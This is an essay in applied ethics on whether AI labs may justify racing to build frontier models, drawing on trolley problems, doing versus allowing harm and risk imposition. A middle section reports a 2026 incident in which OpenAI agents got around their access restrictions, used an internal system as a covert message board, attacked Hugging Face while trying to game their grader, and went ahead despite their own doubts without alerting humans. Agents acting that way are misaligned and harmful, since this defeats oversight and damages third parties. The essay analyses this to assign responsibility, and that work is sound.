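The fourth condition is also difficult for a lab to meet. Erdemović could at least claim that he had expected to destroy artillery. A founder who already believed that AI might kill people and started a company to build it anyway entered the race knowing what it was likely to involve. If soldiers must accept the risk of dying, investors in a speculative technology can accept the risk of losing their money. The lab also has months to look for a way out, while Erdemović had to decide almost at once.

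In other respects the lab's position is better, because it does not know that its model will kill anyone. The majority's rule applies to soldiers who kill innocent people and does not settle how much pressure could excuse exposing people to a small chance of death. A lab that cannot plead duress has less of an excuse for whatever wrong it does, but that alone does not make it worse than Erdemović.

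A lab is more likely to argue, like the older chemist, that its replacement would be worse, because a less careful company would take the lead if it left the race. This is a claim of justification, and it doesn't depend on anyone having threatened the lab. But it holds only if the lab's presence keeps the careless company out, slows it down or makes it safer. George's presence keeps his rival out because the laboratory has only one vacancy, whereas a lab that trains a frontier model leaves its careless rival able to train one too.

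Suppose four labs each train one model, and each model independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. One lab is considering leaving the race.

| What happens | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| The lab stays | 7.8% |
| It leaves and nobody takes its place | 5.9% |
| It leaves and an equally careful newcomer takes its place | 7.8% |
| It leaves and a careless newcomer, whose model has a 3% chance of causing a disaster, takes its place | 8.7% |

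The third outcome resembles the soldier's situation, and the fourth resembles George's. If the second and fourth were the only possible results of leaving, staying would be safer only if the chance of a careless newcomer were above two in three. This calculation leaves out the lab's influence on its three rivals. A careful lab might develop safety methods that they adopt, or it might make them hurry.

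A lab might also try to do good by working slowly. Glover imagines a weapons scientist who plans to do as little as he can without losing his job, but warns that constant deception may corrupt him. A lab that needs a leading position to have influence cannot easily use this strategy, because it would lose that position by working slowly.

Replacement is also rarely as exact as it was at the farm, where another soldier could have fired Erdemović's shots within moments. A rival taking over a lab's work would need to hire its researchers, obtain more computing power and win its customers, all of which takes time. A six-month delay could give a legislature time to act, whereas a few minutes would have helped the prisoners almost not at all. A large lab's departure would also be public. Williams disregards the example George's choice might set because George is not prominent enough for it to matter,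 but that reason does not apply to one of the few companies at the frontier.

None of this proves that a lab would do more good by leaving, since its rivals might absorb its staff quickly and governments might ignore its departure. But Erdemović could see the other soldiers and did not have to guess what they would do, whereas a lab has to estimate how its competitors would respond. The lab also makes money if it concludes that they would replace it, so outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence that they would.

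## The trolley driver, the bystander and the ethics of imposing risk

A lab that joins the race because it expects to be more careful than its rivals is claiming that it is permissible to endanger people to spare them a greater danger. Philosophers have debated such claims for almost sixty years, mostly through thought experiments about a runaway trolley.

Foot began the argument in 1967 with the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer it from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. Foot thinks it is clear that he should steer toward the one man. She compares him with a judge in a town where rioters are holding five hostages. The rioters will kill them unless the judge punishes someone for a certain crime. He doesn't know who committed it, but he could save the hostages by framing an innocent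 man and having him executed. Most of us would be appalled if he did, although he too would be sacrificing one life to save five.

She reasons that the driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge will injure nobody if he leaves the innocent man alone, so he may not do harm to help the hostages.

### Thomson's bystander

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) changes the driver's situation slightly. The driver has fainted, and a bystander is standing beside a switch that would turn the trolley. If the bystander throws the switch, he kills one person, and if he does nothing, he kills nobody but lets five die. Foot's explanation implies that he must leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought he was permitted to throw it.

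Thomson still thought it wrong for a surgeon to cut up a healthy man and give his organs to five dying patients, so she needed another way to distinguish the surgeon from the bystander. The bystander, she argued, takes something that already threatens five people and makes it threaten one person instead. Turning the trolley also would not wrong anybody if the man on the other track escaped. But if someone pushes a fat man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, the push itself wrongs him.

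Creating a new threat is also different from redirecting an old one. Suppose a ceiling is about to fall on five hospital patients, and we can hold it up only by running a machine that sends lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. Thomson thought we may not run the machine. But if fumes were already drifting toward the five from the building next door, she thought we may divert them to the sixth.

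A promise can take this permission away. Thomson imagined a mayor who had put picnic tables for hospital patients on an unused track and guaranteed that no trolley would ever come down it. She thought it plain that the mayor may not turn a trolley onto a patient eating lunch there, even to save five workmen, though some people she asked disagreed. If she is right, a company that has promised not to expose people to a certain danger may lose a permission that its competitors still have.

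In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the bystander. Kamm (2013) sets out and criticizes her new argument in *Who Turned the Trolley?*. In this argument, the bystander can let the five die, turn the trolley onto the one workman, or turn it onto himself. Thomson thought that someone who wants to do a good deed, and could bear the loss himself, may not make another person bear it instead. The bystander therefore may not choose the workman's death over his own. He does not have to die for strangers either, so he may let the five die. Even if he cannot turn the trolley onto himself, he cannot decently force the workman to make a sacrifice that he would refuse to make. Thomson added that the workman has no duty to give up his life and might not agree to do so.

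Shaver (2011) writes in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* that Thomson had despaired of explaining why we may turn a trolley onto someone but may not push someone in front of it. She then came to think both were wrong, which left no difference to explain.

She compared turning the trolley to stealing a stranger's wallet and giving the money to charity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, FitzPatrick replies that the comparison fails. He argues that we already know stealing is wrong except in exceptional cases, and that wanting to keep one's own money does not make a case exceptional. He considers the trolley case exceptional. He thinks that although morality cannot demand that the bystander die, the bystander still has strong reasons to reduce the number of deaths.

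Kamm's counterexamples suggest that Thomson's principle about bearing the burden of one's own good deeds is too broad. A witness may give evidence that sends a criminal to prison, though she would not have to testify against herself. I may put a shield around the five workmen knowing that the trolley will bounce off it and kill someone else, though I would not have to if it would bounce toward me. But the shield, like the switch, only redirects a trolley that was already threatening people, and Kamm accepts that other arguments might still forbid imposing a particular burden.

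### Before and after a lab enters the race

Before a lab exists, its founders are bystanders. They have built nothing that threatens anyone, and if they stay out of the race and a rival causes a disaster, they will at most have allowed it. If they join because they think a careful competitor would make the others more careful, they will be sending a second trolley down the line in the hope that the first slows down, rather than turning one that is already moving. That is more like running the machine that holds up the ceiling, which even Thomson's 1985 view, the more lenient of the two, does not permit.

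Even after entering the race, the lab can cancel its next training run, so it faces the bystander's choice again each time it considers training a model. Foot's driver, by contrast, will do harm whatever he chooses because his brakes have failed.

Thomson's later argument is even less favorable to a lab that is already racing. Kamm quotes her example of a motorist whose brakes fail. He will hit five people if he goes straight and one if he steers right, and he will kill only himself if he steers left. Thomson thinks the driver, unlike a bystander, must sacrifice himself, because he would otherwise kill people unjustly. A lab that could stop only by ruining itself has a similar choice, but it would lose a company rather than a life. If Thomson is right about the driver, the heavy loss in premise 3 of the level-playing-field defense cannot excuse a lab that would otherwise do serious harm,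 although a lab that only imposes a risk might not have to sacrifice as much.

Kamm also points out that even a driver who will otherwise kill five people may not kill fewer people by just any means. He may not press a button that drops a fat man in front of the trolley, or set off a bomb that will stop it but kill a bystander. A lab that really had to choose between two harms would still need to show that its way of causing the smaller one was permissible.

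### Letting yourself do harm

A lab cannot undo everything it has done. It may have released models, published methods that its rivals now use, or made those rivals hurry. If it does nothing about the resulting dangers, it is failing to prevent harm that it helped set in motion.

Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. The usual example is a woman who poisons a teapot from which her victim drinks every afternoon. If she doesn't warn him in time, she both lets him drink the tea and kills him. Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna have used such cases to challenge the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing. Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* describes two versions that support opposite conclusions.

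In one case, the poisoner has time either to warn her victim or to save two strangers from drowning. It seems she must warn the victim, although a passerby who could rescue either one person or two should usually rescue the two. In the other case, two people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over a stranger trapped on the road. It seems she may not do this, although someone who must kill either one person or two should kill one. Letting yourself do harm therefore appears harder to justify than letting other people come to harm, but easier to justify than doing harm now.

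Thomson had reached a similar verdict in 1985 about a surgeon who gave five patients a chemical that destroyed their organs, hoping to inherit their money. He now repents, and could save them by killing a healthy man for his organs. If he refuses, he will have murdered five people, but Thomson thinks he still may not operate. It matters that the poisoning is in the past, she argues, because he has to choose among the options open to him now, and he can no longer choose not to poison his patients. He also may not kill an innocent man to improve his own moral record.

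Persson finds this unsatisfying. He finds it mysterious that what we are doing at present should have special importance, and he thinks it somewhat self-indulgent to care more for our own victims than for other people's. To solve the problem, Unruh classifies letting oneself do harm as an unusual way of allowing harm, and adds that people have a further reason to deal with threats they created. Her account fits both versions of the poisoning, but she still has to explain why our own agency should matter in this way.

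She also argues that companies and governments can let themselves do harm, because they continue to exist when the people running them change. A government that once paid for coal-fired power stations lets itself do harm if, fifty years later, it could combat climate change but does not. By the same reasoning, new managers at a lab could not disown a dangerous model just because their predecessors released it. They would have more reason to fix it than to fix an equally dangerous model from a rival.

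A lab might instead argue that it must stay at the frontier to repair the damage from a race it helped start. The case of the surgeon's poisoned patients counts against this argument. Responsibility for an old danger requires a lab to do more of what it is already permitted to do, such as sharing its safety research or paying for defenses, but does not permit it to expose more people to harm.

Another of Hanna's cases is closer to the choice of whether to leave the race. A woman has set off a threat that is about to kill five people. She then presses a button that will save them but kill one other person. A second button would undo the first, sparing the one and leaving the five to die. Hanna thinks the woman was wrong to press the first button and so must press the second. Unruh is less sure, because the five are now safe and pressing the second button would put them back in danger.

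A lab that should never have entered the race might say something similar if its rivals had become more careful because of it, since they might relax once it left. But it would need evidence that it was restraining them. The argument would also be a reason for the lab to keep its influence, which need not mean training more powerful models. Unruh adds another button, which disables the button that undoes the first. If Hanna is right that we should reverse our wrongs when we can, we should also avoid making them irreversible. A lab that lets anyone download its model can't withdraw it later.

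### Why some risks must be permissible

The people in these examples know that someone will die, whereas a lab imposes a risk. Hardly anybody could live by a rule against imposing any risk of death on others, because it would forbid driving and most building work. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, report that an average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that about three accidents in every thousand are fatal, which gives a lifetime chance of roughly 1% of being involved in a fatal accident.

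How small a risk must be before we can ignore it depends on how bad the harm would be, so we cannot ignore every risk below a fixed probability. MacAskill and Mogensen show this with an example. Suppose pressing a button would bring you a modest benefit, and the chance that it would kill one person is just below the cutoff. You are about to press it when you learn that it would instead kill a million people, with the same probability. You obviously need to think again. A lab therefore cannot dismiss a catastrophe just because it is unlikely.

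Robert Nozick had already asked, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), how small a chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it no longer violates them. He considered permitting risky activities if the people who undertook them compensated those they hurt, or everyone they endangered. A lab could do neither, because nobody can compensate people whom a catastrophe has killed, and paying even $1,000 to each of the eight billion people endangered would cost $8 trillion. Nozick also thought that if we forbid someone to do an ordinary and important thing because he is unusually dangerous, as when we stop a person with epilepsy from driving, we should compensate him for the disadvantage. A lab forbidden to train frontier models could hardly demand such compensation, since training them is not part of ordinary life.

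Philosophers also disagree about whether a risk wrongs anybody when no harm follows. Thomson discussed the question in her essay *Imposing Risks* and in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), where she doubted that people have a general right against having risks imposed on them. On such a view, a driver who speeds through a village and hits nobody may have acted badly, but she has not violated the villagers' rights. John Oberdiek disagrees in *Imposing Risk* (2017). He compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk. Even if that person never steps on one, they have fewer safe paths and so less freedom to decide how to live. If Oberdiek is right, a lab whose models never cause a disaster may still have wronged the people it endangered. A worldwide danger is also worse than the traps in one respect, because nobody can avoid it.

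In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be endangered by others and asks when it can be overridden. He thinks people may impose risks on one another as part of a fair exchange. You may endanger me by driving if I may do the same to you and the whole arrangement is fair and works to my advantage. This explains the permission to drive better than a cutoff does, since even people without cars rely on ambulances and deliveries. It is much less clear that it permits what a lab does. Hardly anyone the lab endangers also endangers it in return by training a frontier model, so the lab would have to argue that the public receives a fair share of the benefits. New medicines might count toward that share, but people would also need some say over how much danger they accepted in exchange.

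Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, judge acts by asking whether someone could reasonably reject every principle that permits them. They disagree about whether to consider people's objections before or after the outcome of a risk is known. The objection of someone killed by a car seems far stronger than any one driver's interest in getting to work, so considering only outcomes could rule out driving. Johann Frick and others therefore consider people's prospects beforehand, when each person has only a tiny chance of dying on the road and benefits from living in a world with cars.

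This defense of driving works because the danger to each person is small. If a catastrophe that killed everyone had an 18% chance of happening, each person would have an 18% chance of dying in it, and few people would accept that risk in return for better software. They might accept it if the alternative were worse, as a lab claims it is when it says that its presence makes the race safer.

### The argument that leads to paralysis

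MacAskill and Mogensen think that a strict duty not to do harm faces a far bigger problem than the risk of causing a car accident. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can determine which sperm fertilizes the egg, and therefore who is born. That person will cause some accidents and prevent others, and so will any descendants. Over a long enough period, the trip may lead to thousands of deaths and prevent about as many.

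They compare such a trip to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns you a dollar, and it also saves a life if the total is below average and kills someone otherwise. If doing harm is harder to justify than failing to help, the chance of saving somebody does not make up for the chance of killing somebody, so you should not roll the dice. It seems to follow that you should also stay home from the supermarket, and do as little as possible for the rest of your life.

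MacAskill and Mogensen treat this conclusion as absurd. They suggest that people who believe in the duty could avoid the conclusion by also accepting a very demanding duty to improve the distant future, which would give them a strong enough reason to act. They reject the simpler reply that we do not do harm if it reaches the victim through another person's free choice. They argue that an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if the dictator could buy them elsewhere. On this view, a lab could not disregard a harm done with its models just because a customer chose to do it.

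Unruh offers a less demanding reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), based on ex ante risk, the chance of harm a person faces before anyone knows how things will turn out. The distant effects of a trip to buy milk are as likely to save any particular person as to kill her, so the trip does not raise her ex ante risk. Unruh therefore holds that the stricter standard for doing harm does not apply to the trip.

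This answer seems more natural, because a driver who speeds past a school raises the children's risk, while one who buys milk has only changed history in ways nobody could predict. It also gives a lab a surprisingly good argument. If its entry made everyone safer overall, it would not have raised anyone's ex ante risk, even though its own systems were dangerous.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a p = 20% chance of an AI catastrophe if a certain lab stays out of the race. If the lab enters, its own systems add s = 6 percentage points of risk, but its rivals become more careful, and the risk from them falls to r = 12%. These figures are invented, and they cover only the first catastrophe so that the risks can be added.

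| What happens | Risk from rivals | Risk from the lab | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab stays out | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| It enters and rivals become more careful | 12% | 6% | 18% |
| It enters and rivals hurry | 16% | 6% | 22% |

Entry lowers the total only if the fall in the rivals' risk is larger than the risk the lab adds, or

p − r > s.

In the second row, the risk from rivals falls by 8 percentage points and the lab adds 6, so the total risk falls by 2 points. But the lab itself now imposes a 6% chance of catastrophe, when it would have imposed none by staying out.

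How much that matters depends on how much harder it is to justify doing harm than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen follow a method of Seth Lazar's, which weights the moral reasons for and against each outcome by its probability. If a point of risk that the lab creates needs k times as much benefit to justify it, entry is permissible only if

p − r ≥ k·s.

With these figures, the 8 points of risk the lab prevents must be at least k times the 6 points it adds, so k can be no higher than about 1.33. If k were 2, the lab would have to cut its rivals' risk to 8% instead of 12%. Even a lab that eliminated its rivals' risk would prevent only 20 points while adding 6, so it would fail if k were above about 3.33.

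The trolley literature suggests that k may be much higher than this. Foot and Thomson both thought it wrong to release fumes that kill one person in order to save five others, which implies a k above 5. At that level, no lab that added 6 points could justify entering, however much good it did. If Quinn's view of rights is correct, no fixed multiple may capture the difference between doing and allowing harm.

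In the third row, the newcomer makes its rivals hurry. Their risk still falls, perhaps because they copy some of its safety methods, but only by 4 points. The newcomer then fails the test at any k of 1 or more, because the total risk has risen to 22%.

A lab deciding whether to enter would not know which row it would end up in. If those were the only two possibilities, it would need to be more than 50% confident that its rivals would become more careful just to expect a lower total. If k were 1.2, it would need to be at least 80% confident. It would also have to be right about its own systems, because the gain in the second row disappears if they add 8 points instead of 6.

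### The same people, who were not asked

The fumes example may set k too high for the lab. The sixth patient was safe until somebody turned on the machine, and turning it on did not benefit him. In the invented example, the lab endangers the same people its rivals were already endangering, and each of them is less likely to die than before.

Suppose the six workmen draw lots each morning for their places on the tracks. Before the draw, each has a five in six chance of being killed if the trolley goes straight on, but only a one in six chance if a bystander turns it. All six would have reason to want the bystander to turn it. This is a good argument for a k close to 1, and a contractualist who considers people's prospects before the draw could accept it. Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument also supports a k close to 1. If k is 1, the lab may enter in the second row of the table, but still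 not in the third.

This reasoning calls for some caution because it offsets one risk with another, which *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh, 2020) treats as a separate problem for the doctrine. It also applies only to dangers that fall on everyone alike. If a lab's model helped criminals shut down a hospital that its rivals' models would never have threatened, the hospital's patients would be much more like the man on the side track. For them, a lower chance of extinction might outweigh the added danger of an attack, but the lab would have to show that the trade benefits the patients themselves, not only the world as a whole.

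Nobody asked the people bearing these risks, and that counts against the lab. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of dying from a disease, and an operation would cut her total risk to 18%, including 6 points from the operation itself. A surgeon may operate without asking if she is unconscious and time is short, but if she is awake he has to ask her, and she may refuse even if he is right about the numbers. She might also want to know whether there is a safer treatment. People asked to choose between a 20% and an 18% chance of catastrophe might likewise say they want a rule that reduces the danger from every lab.

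A lab cannot infer that people consent to the risk because they use its products. Thomson rejected a similar suggestion, that the workmen in the trolley case agree to be run over by taking a job on the tracks. But requiring the consent of every person on earth would be too strict, since a single refusal could block almost any activity, including one that made everyone safer. It is more reasonable to require that a government answerable to the people at risk see the lab's evidence and decide whether the lab may proceed. A lab that campaigns for binding limits on everyone does not thereby get governments' permission to add to the danger in the meantime.

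Even a lab that was right to enter the race would have to accept being stopped. Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the trolley toward the man on the side track, but that the man may send it back if he can, because he never had a duty to give up his life. If she is right, the public would not have to prove that a lab had done anything wrong before forbidding it to train its next model.

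## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and who does the harm

The objection to the level-playing-field defense assumes that a lab creates a hazard, whereas the taxpayer only declines to help. But an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer), a customer or a rival company usually comes between a lab executive's decisions and any injury. Whether the lab does the harm, enables it or merely allows it may depend on which of these comes in between.

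In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running inside OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to.

### What the agents did

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to training runs in May and June. In many of those runs, OpenAI had not given the agents access to the internet or to one another, but some got around both restrictions. An internal team noticed signs of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security staff repaired the system involved, but the leaders of the repair did not know that agents had been using it as a message board. OpenAI then resumed testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses.

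The agents were in contact again by July 8. They broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and the company locked them out on July 13. They then turned to OpenAI's own research systems, until a security alert on July 19 prompted staff to start shutting down the tests. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and admitted its involvement the next day.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reported that the agents also reached five customer datasets, and *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that they got into accounts on four other public services. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026),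 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that more capable agents with the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. He added that other labs, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents.

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, three outside researchers from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete by permitted means, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would grade them and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. They were wrong about how the grading worked,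 and the attack did not raise their scores.

The agents often noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues found that these doubts rarely changed what the agents did, although at least one refused to take part. None tried to alert a human. The investigators did not examine how training had produced this behavior. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts, and warn that its summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

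OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened. It quarantined the research model responsible for most of the attack, isolated its test systems more strictly and paused some training. It also began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It already had monitors that could do this but had not applied them to this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

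### Enabling harm and removing barriers

Foot counted enabling as a way of allowing harm, but Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat it as a third category alongside doing and allowing. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard 2019) explains their view using three of their examples. In each, a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man called Bill.

| Sue's part in it | Did she do something that mattered to the harm? | Does a complete causal process link her act to Bill? | Category |
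|---|---|---|---|
| She pushes the cart | Yes | Yes | Doing harm |
| She removes a rock that would have stopped the cart | Yes | No | Enabling harm |
| She does not put a rock in the cart's way | No | No | Allowing harm |

Barry and Øverland think people must accept much greater losses to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater losses to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, bases this on what the victim can say. A victim can usually complain that he would be fine if the person who did or enabled the harm had not been around, but he cannot say this of someone who merely failed to rescue him. This bears on premise 3, that whoever stops alone loses heavily. If Barry and Øverland are right, a lab that only enables harm must still accept a larger loss than the taxpayer to avoid it, though a smaller one than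 if it did the harm itself.

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, instead counts some removals of barriers as killing and others as letting die. If a man jumps from a burning building and his enemy pulls away the net that a firefighter has just placed below him, the enemy kills him. If your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a poor village, and you phone to stop him, you only let the villagers die. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes McMahan's test, withdrawing protection counts as allowing harm only if you provided the protection yourself and it either needs more from you to keep working or has not yet started to work.

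This test fits OpenAI's case poorly, because McMahan's examples concern a danger that is already there, like the fire, and OpenAI's agents threatened nobody until OpenAI ran them. The company ran the July tests without several safeguards that it uses in its public products. Because it had built those safeguards and had to keep running them, leaving them off might count under McMahan's test as merely allowing harm. A better comparison is a hangman who opens the trapdoor under an innocent man with a noose around his neck. The hangman removes a barrier, and he may even own the trapdoor, but he plainly kills the man. Samuel Rickless explains that nothing was threatening the man until the hangman pulled the lever.

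### When another person's act breaks the chain

OpenAI could still reply that it only ran a test, and that the agents chose to attack Hugging Face. Lawyers have an old rule for such arguments, *novus actus interveniens* (a new intervening act). John Gardner, in *Causation in the Law*, gives the example of a burglar whose victim calls the police. An officer comes to investigate and steals the victim's wallet. The officer would not have been there without the burglary, but courts are unlikely to hold the burglar responsible for the theft of the wallet.

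In English law, another person's act breaks the chain of causation only if it is free, deliberate and informed, according to tutor2u's *Case: R v Pagett*. The study site PastPaperHero describes a 2007 case in which a man prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who injected himself and died. The House of Lords overturned the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the dead man had made a voluntary and informed choice.

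The rule has limits. Gardner describes a British case in which a government department took young offenders to the seaside, where they vandalized some yachts. The department was responsible in tort law (the law of civil wrongs) because vandalism by young offenders was fairly predictable. The rule also doesn't protect someone who kills with a mechanism, such as a gun fired by a tripwire. The law treats him as having killed directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance.

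### Whether an AI agent's act breaks the chain

An AI agent seems to fall between the young offenders and the spring-gun. The best argument for treating its act as a new one is that OpenAI's agents, unlike a spring-gun, did much of what we expect of people who act deliberately. Their instructions allowed only one way of completing each task, and they looked for others. They wrote down objections to the attack and went ahead anyway.

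Ordinary people also tend to see an AI as a cause in its own right. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. When the researchers added the AI's developer, which corresponds to the lab, participants judged it highly causal as well. Ratings of the user fell, but ratings of the AI did not. Participants therefore seem to have thought that both the AI and its developer caused the harm, which leaves the developer with considerable responsibility.

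The arguments on the other side are stronger. Training shapes what an agent tends to do, so its choice is less independent of its developer than the heroin user's choice was of his supplier. Unlike most employers who hire a dishonest worker, a developer may have spent months rewarding the dishonesty. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had reinforced them.

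The attack was also a foreseeable kind of harm, like the damage to the yachts. OpenAI was testing whether its models could break into software, and it had already seen agents get around their restrictions. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the later wrongs of a high-risk AI system do not break the chain of causation from its developer, because they are the risk the developer created by building it. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly places liability on the developer when an agent abandons its user's goals without the user's knowledge. A developer might answer that nobody can predict what an autonomous agent will do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) accepts that this could make negligence hard to prove, but warns against assuming that developers can foresee the benefits of their systems and not the harms.

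Treating the agents more like people would not help OpenAI much either. If they resembled employees, the law could hold the company responsible for wrongs they committed in the course of their work, as it does with human employees. For the victim, it may not matter whether the attacker is a person or a machine. Kamm points out that a machine can violate a person's moral status just as a human can.

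Woollard thinks that conventions people have yet to establish will partly determine how the distinction between doing and allowing applies to the designers and users of machines. Still, "doing" seems the most natural description of OpenAI's part in the attack. It trained the agents, gave them their tasks and ran them on its own computers, and no other person's free choice came between those decisions and the attack. OpenAI did not intend the harm, but a motorist who runs someone over without noticing also does harm without intending it.

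The level-playing-field defense hardly excuses harm of this kind. OpenAI says its new precautions have meant significant costs and delays, so premise 3 may have some force. But premise 4, that stopping alone would barely reduce the harm, is false here, because OpenAI could have prevented the attack by monitoring its own agents, without cooperation from its rivals. OpenAI expects other companies' models to reach similar capabilities soon, which would expose Hugging Face to more attackers but would not make the July attack any less avoidable.

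### Customers who misuse a model

If a customer uses a model to rob a bank, someone other than the lab has made a free and informed choice. In another version of Carro and Lagnado's experiment, the user told the AI to hack the accounts, and participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. They blamed the AI more when it chose the method itself.

The lab is not fully excused. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* expects developers to argue that a user who jailbreaks a model (gets it to ignore its safeguards) breaks the chain of causation. The developers would have to prove who the user was, that a jailbreak took place, and perhaps that their safeguards were good enough. *Operational Agency* says a malicious instruction can break the chain, but a developer may still share liability for carelessly making a tool so easy to exploit.

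In Barry and Øverland's terms, the lab enables the harm by supplying the means. Barry puts selling weapons to a dictator in the same category, and calls knowingly providing the means of harm a particularly problematic way of contributing to it. A lab usually knows much less about its customers than the arms seller knows about the dictator. It may know only that a few of its millions of users will be criminals, so its position is better than the arms seller's but worse than the taxpayer's.

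A lab is harder to excuse under McMahan's test when its model gives criminals abilities they lacked. Their lack of skill protected the public before the lab existed, and nobody had to maintain that protection. If supplying the skill counts as removing a barrier, the lab does harm under the test rather than allowing it. That verdict seems too harsh where the harm also depends on a criminal's free choice, and Barry and Øverland's middle category fits better. But a lab that drops its misuse filter can't claim merely to have withdrawn its own protection, since people needed the filter only because the lab had released the model.

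### Rivals who hurry or copy

A lab can also contribute to harm that its rivals cause. It might publish a method that a careless rival uses, or release a model that frightens the rival into shortening its safety tests. Publishing the method enables any harm that follows, because it supplies a means. Frightening the rival is harder to classify. The lab influences the outcome, but it supplies no tool and removes no safeguard, and the rival's managers decide to shorten the tests. Gardner suggests that the law makes people bear more of the risk of others' actions when they give those others a reason to act than when they merely give them an opportunity. If so, a lab that makes its rivals hurry cannot dismiss the consequences as the rivals' responsibility alone.

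Much of what rivals do would happen without the lab, though, and to that extent the lab merely allows it. Even where the lab does contribute, its contribution may be unnecessary. Barry imagines ten people who separately dump waste into a river and poison a woman, Sally, when the waste of any five would have killed her. He argues that all ten are responsible for her death, although none of them made a difference to it. But he thinks their reasons not to dump are easier to override than if their waste had been needed to kill her. If dumping would save two other people, it is permissible for Susan, one of the ten, to add her waste when she knows the others will dump enough to kill Sally anyway, but not when Sally would survive without it.

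Barry then asks whether Susan may dump her waste to save her job, which is close to a lab's argument that stopping would ruin it. He doubts it, and thinks she would owe Sally compensation even if dumping were permissible. A lab whose rivals would race without it is therefore in a somewhat better position than one whose progress determines how fast its rivals move, but saving its business may still not justify contributing.

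The objection that a lab creates the hazard is therefore strongest for harm by the lab's own systems and considerably weaker for harm through its rivals. Premise 4, by contrast, is weakest for harm by the lab's own systems. A lab may be right that it can't stop its competitors from racing, and for that part of the danger its position is closest to the taxpayer's. But it most needs an excuse for the danger from its own agents, and it can do a great deal about that danger by holding back alone.

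### The benefits of the same models

A lab does more than create a hazard. Most models do no grave harm, and many people find them useful. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. After the attack, OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If these hopes are well founded, a lab that stops may be letting people die whom it could have saved. That would give the lab a reason to continue, while the taxpayer has no comparable reason to keep her money.

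Benefits of this size could help justify imposing some risk, especially on people who share in them. But they do not change who does the harm when something goes wrong, just as a surgeon who saves most of her patients has still killed the one whose artery she cuts by mistake. The benefits also come mainly from models that the public can use, whereas a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the July attack.

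A lab also can't easily combine this argument with premise 4. If its rivals would build much the same models without it, they would presumably find most of the same cures. A lab that says its absence would barely reduce the danger has to say the same about the benefits, unless it can show that it does some good its rivals would not.

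## Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause alone

A lab that relies on the level-playing-field defense says it will hold back if its rivals do. Anthropic seemed to promise more in September 2023, when it published a policy of not training or releasing models that could cause a catastrophe until it had strong enough safeguards. Many people understood this to mean that it would stop even if nobody else did. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, arguing that one company pausing alone might make the world less safe.

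### What Anthropic had promised

The last version before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), set thresholds for models' abilities and required certain safeguards at each one. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) against misuse and against theft by criminals.

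If Anthropic could not provide these protections immediately, it would use temporary measures that were just as good. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

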